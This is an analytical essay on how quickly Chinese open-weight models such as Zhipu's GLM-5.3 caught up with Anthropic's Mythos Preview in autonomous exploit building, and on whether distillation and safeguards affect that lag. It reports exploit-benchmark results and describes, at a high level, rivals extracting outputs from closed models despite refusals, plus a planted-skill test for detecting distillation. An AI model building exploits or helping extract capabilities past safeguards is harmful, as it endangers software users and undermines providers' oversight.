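The House Homeland Security Committee and the House China committee write that an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits at a comparable level only five months later. They conclude that the assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer holds in critical areas of national security, particularly cybersecurity.

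Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which developed Mythos Preview, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview can both build exploits without human help. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. That difference is well within chance. The article also reports success rates of 4 per cent for GLM-5.3 and 6 per cent for Mythos Preview on an internal Anthropic test of taking full control of a program. That test used 100 tasks, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, so the rates represent about four and six successes.

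The committees summarise these tests accurately, but they don't mention how narrow the tests are, and they measure the gap to April's model rather than to the current ones. Zhipu's own results, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, show GLM-5.3 well behind the later Claude Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0 for Mythos 5, and completed 130 attack tasks in another test, compared with 247.

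The interval also depends on which dates are used. Fasano and colleagues also write of five months, though their report came out almost six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The two models were announced just over four months apart. But scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, and counting from then makes the interval more than five and a half months. All of these figures are close to the 4 to 7 months that AISI had already measured for earlier models. Zhipu kept up through an unusually large jump, however, and that is new. AISI had warned in July that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would manage this.

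Zhipu also improved quickly, going from 0 to 4 per cent on Anthropic's internal test between June and August. Anthropic had gone from 0 to 6 per cent between February and April. According to Kumari, the earlier models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, solved none of the tasks.

### Who could have taught GLM-5.3?

Mythos Preview is an unlikely source for distillation, because few organisations had access to it and Anthropic has not reported any extraction from it. But other models with similar skills were on general sale. UK AISI lists GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 through its API from 23 April, 16 days after the Mythos Preview announcement and 16 weeks before the GLM-5.3 announcement. By July, UK AISI and CAISI had seen four publicly released closed models complete the whole simulated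 attack. Epoch AI also reports that in Project Glasswing, the security company Palo Alto Networks found OpenAI's models very effective at identifying flaws.

Distillers did not have full access to these models. The two institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, but a customer would often have been refused. According to Anthropic, the safeguards spoiled the results when Zhipu tried Fable 5. Still, a model that refuses to write an attack can help a distiller a great deal with reading code, finding bugs and planning long jobs.

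Researchers quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) suggested, without proof, that Zhipu had already distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The timing makes Opus 4.8 a doubtful source, because it came out in late May, about two weeks before GLM-5.2. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 one day after the US government restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Zhipu would have had much more time to use GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 for GLM-5.3.

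Zhipu attributes the improvement to having GLM-5.3 practice cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so the improvement came from post-training. That is consistent with either practice or distillation, since developers do both at that stage.

A comparison with Moonshot slightly favours practice over copying as the explanation for GLM-5.3's results. Anthropic counted 23 million exchanges by Moonshot and 3.4 million by Zhipu, yet Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored zero on the exploit-building tests where Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview. If the amount of copying decided the outcome, K3 should have done better. However, the counts cover different periods, and most of Moonshot's requests may have been unrelated to security.

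The episode shows that withholding one model does not keep a skill away from rivals for long when competitors sell models with similar skills. The limited release may still have delayed Zhipu, which might have matched the skill by June if it could have trained on Mythos Preview's outputs. The months of limited release were also useful apart from the race with China, because the organisations in Glasswing used them to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

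### What else changed

Computing power is probably the biggest confounder, and it can lengthen or shorten the lag. American chip controls, in force since 2022, should widen the gap, as should the leaders' much larger spending. But Chinese developers' computing power has also grown. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4.2 × 10²⁴ calculations to train V3.2, released in December 2025, and 9.7 × 10²⁴ to train V4-Pro, released less than five months later. A lag that stays at four months could mean that restrictions have no effect, or that they delayed DeepSeek by several months and it made up the delay by using more than twice as much computation.

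Talent and published research mostly help followers. DeepSeek's paper on R1, for example, showed other developers how to train a reasoning model. It came out in January 2025, just as American providers were hiding their traces, so in the following months developers had less access to closed models but much better public instructions.

Developers can also train models specifically to do well on public benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly for this reason, so the ECI may understate their lag. The choice of benchmarks can favor a model too. In Moonshot's own results, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, but according to scaling01, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested cyber skills or very long documents.

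The measured gap shrinks when an American company withholds its best model, because Epoch AI can score only models with enough public results. Limited release may therefore both slow Chinese developers and make them look closer to the frontier. scaling01 thinks this explains much of K3's apparent success.

He also looked for signs of distillation in the speed of progress. Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since some time between August and October 2025. As he acknowledges, this date is not a good estimate of when large-scale distillation began. He lists several other explanations for the faster improvement, including that catching up is easier than leading, that the index rewards skills developers can easily practise, and that he examined only the two fastest Chinese companies. The date also doesn't fit the US agencies' claim that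 the campaigns began in late 2024.

### How to isolate the effect

The next Chinese model's score won't settle whether the gap has changed, because an effect of the size people are arguing about would be too small to detect in a single score. By scaling01's estimate, Moonshot's ECI score rises by about 14 points a year and Zhipu's by about 16, so a three-month delay would lower the score of a model released on a given date by about 4 points. His 90 per cent interval for K3 is slightly wider than that, and Epoch AI's for Kimi K2.6 covers almost 11 points.

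Researchers could instead compare several developers before and after a block, as Kreitmeir and Raschky did with Italian programmers and others. In a hypothetical example, developers relying on Claude gained 16 points a year before Anthropic's new safeguards and 12 afterwards, while similar developers that never used Claude went from 14 to 13. The first group slowed by 4 points and the second by 1, so the estimated effect is a slowdown of 3 points a year. The second group would be hard to find in practice. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese developers of distilling its models, but companies it hasn't accused may also distil. European developers such as Mistral face different chip rules, which makes them less comparable.

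Another approach is to compare different skills within one developer's models. If distillation drives catching up, a follower should lag further behind in skills that closed models refuse to demonstrate than in those they demonstrate freely. GLM-5.3 is some evidence against this, since it caught up quickly in exploit building, which American providers tightly restrict. But Zhipu chose to train its model in that skill, and one case cannot separate the effect of distillation from that of the developer's own training. A fair test would need many pairs of similarly difficult skills, with private questions that no developer could train on.

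American developers could run a cleaner experiment on their own models. Thinking Machines, for example, could repeat Inkling's fine-tuning without the text from Kimi, keep everything else the same and publish both scores. The difference would measure how much a strong teacher adds to a large modern model, including after reinforcement learning, though only for an open-weight teacher.

A provider could also train its model in a harmless invented skill, such as an unusual notation for recording chess games, and let it appear in ordinary replies. If a rival's model later used the notation, its developer would almost certainly have trained on those replies or on copies of them. The provider could plant two such skills, show the model's reasoning for only one, and see how much worse rivals learned the other. This test would come closest to measuring the effect of hiding the chain of thought, though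 only for a toy skill.

The strongest safeguards date from the second half of 2026, so most Chinese models trained entirely under them will appear in 2027. By then the American rule on overseas data centres will also have had an effect. Moonshot rents its training capacity abroad, so both measures affect it, whereas a developer with enough chips in China would be affected mainly by the safeguards. Comparing the two developers could help to separate the effect of losing chips from that of losing access to Claude.
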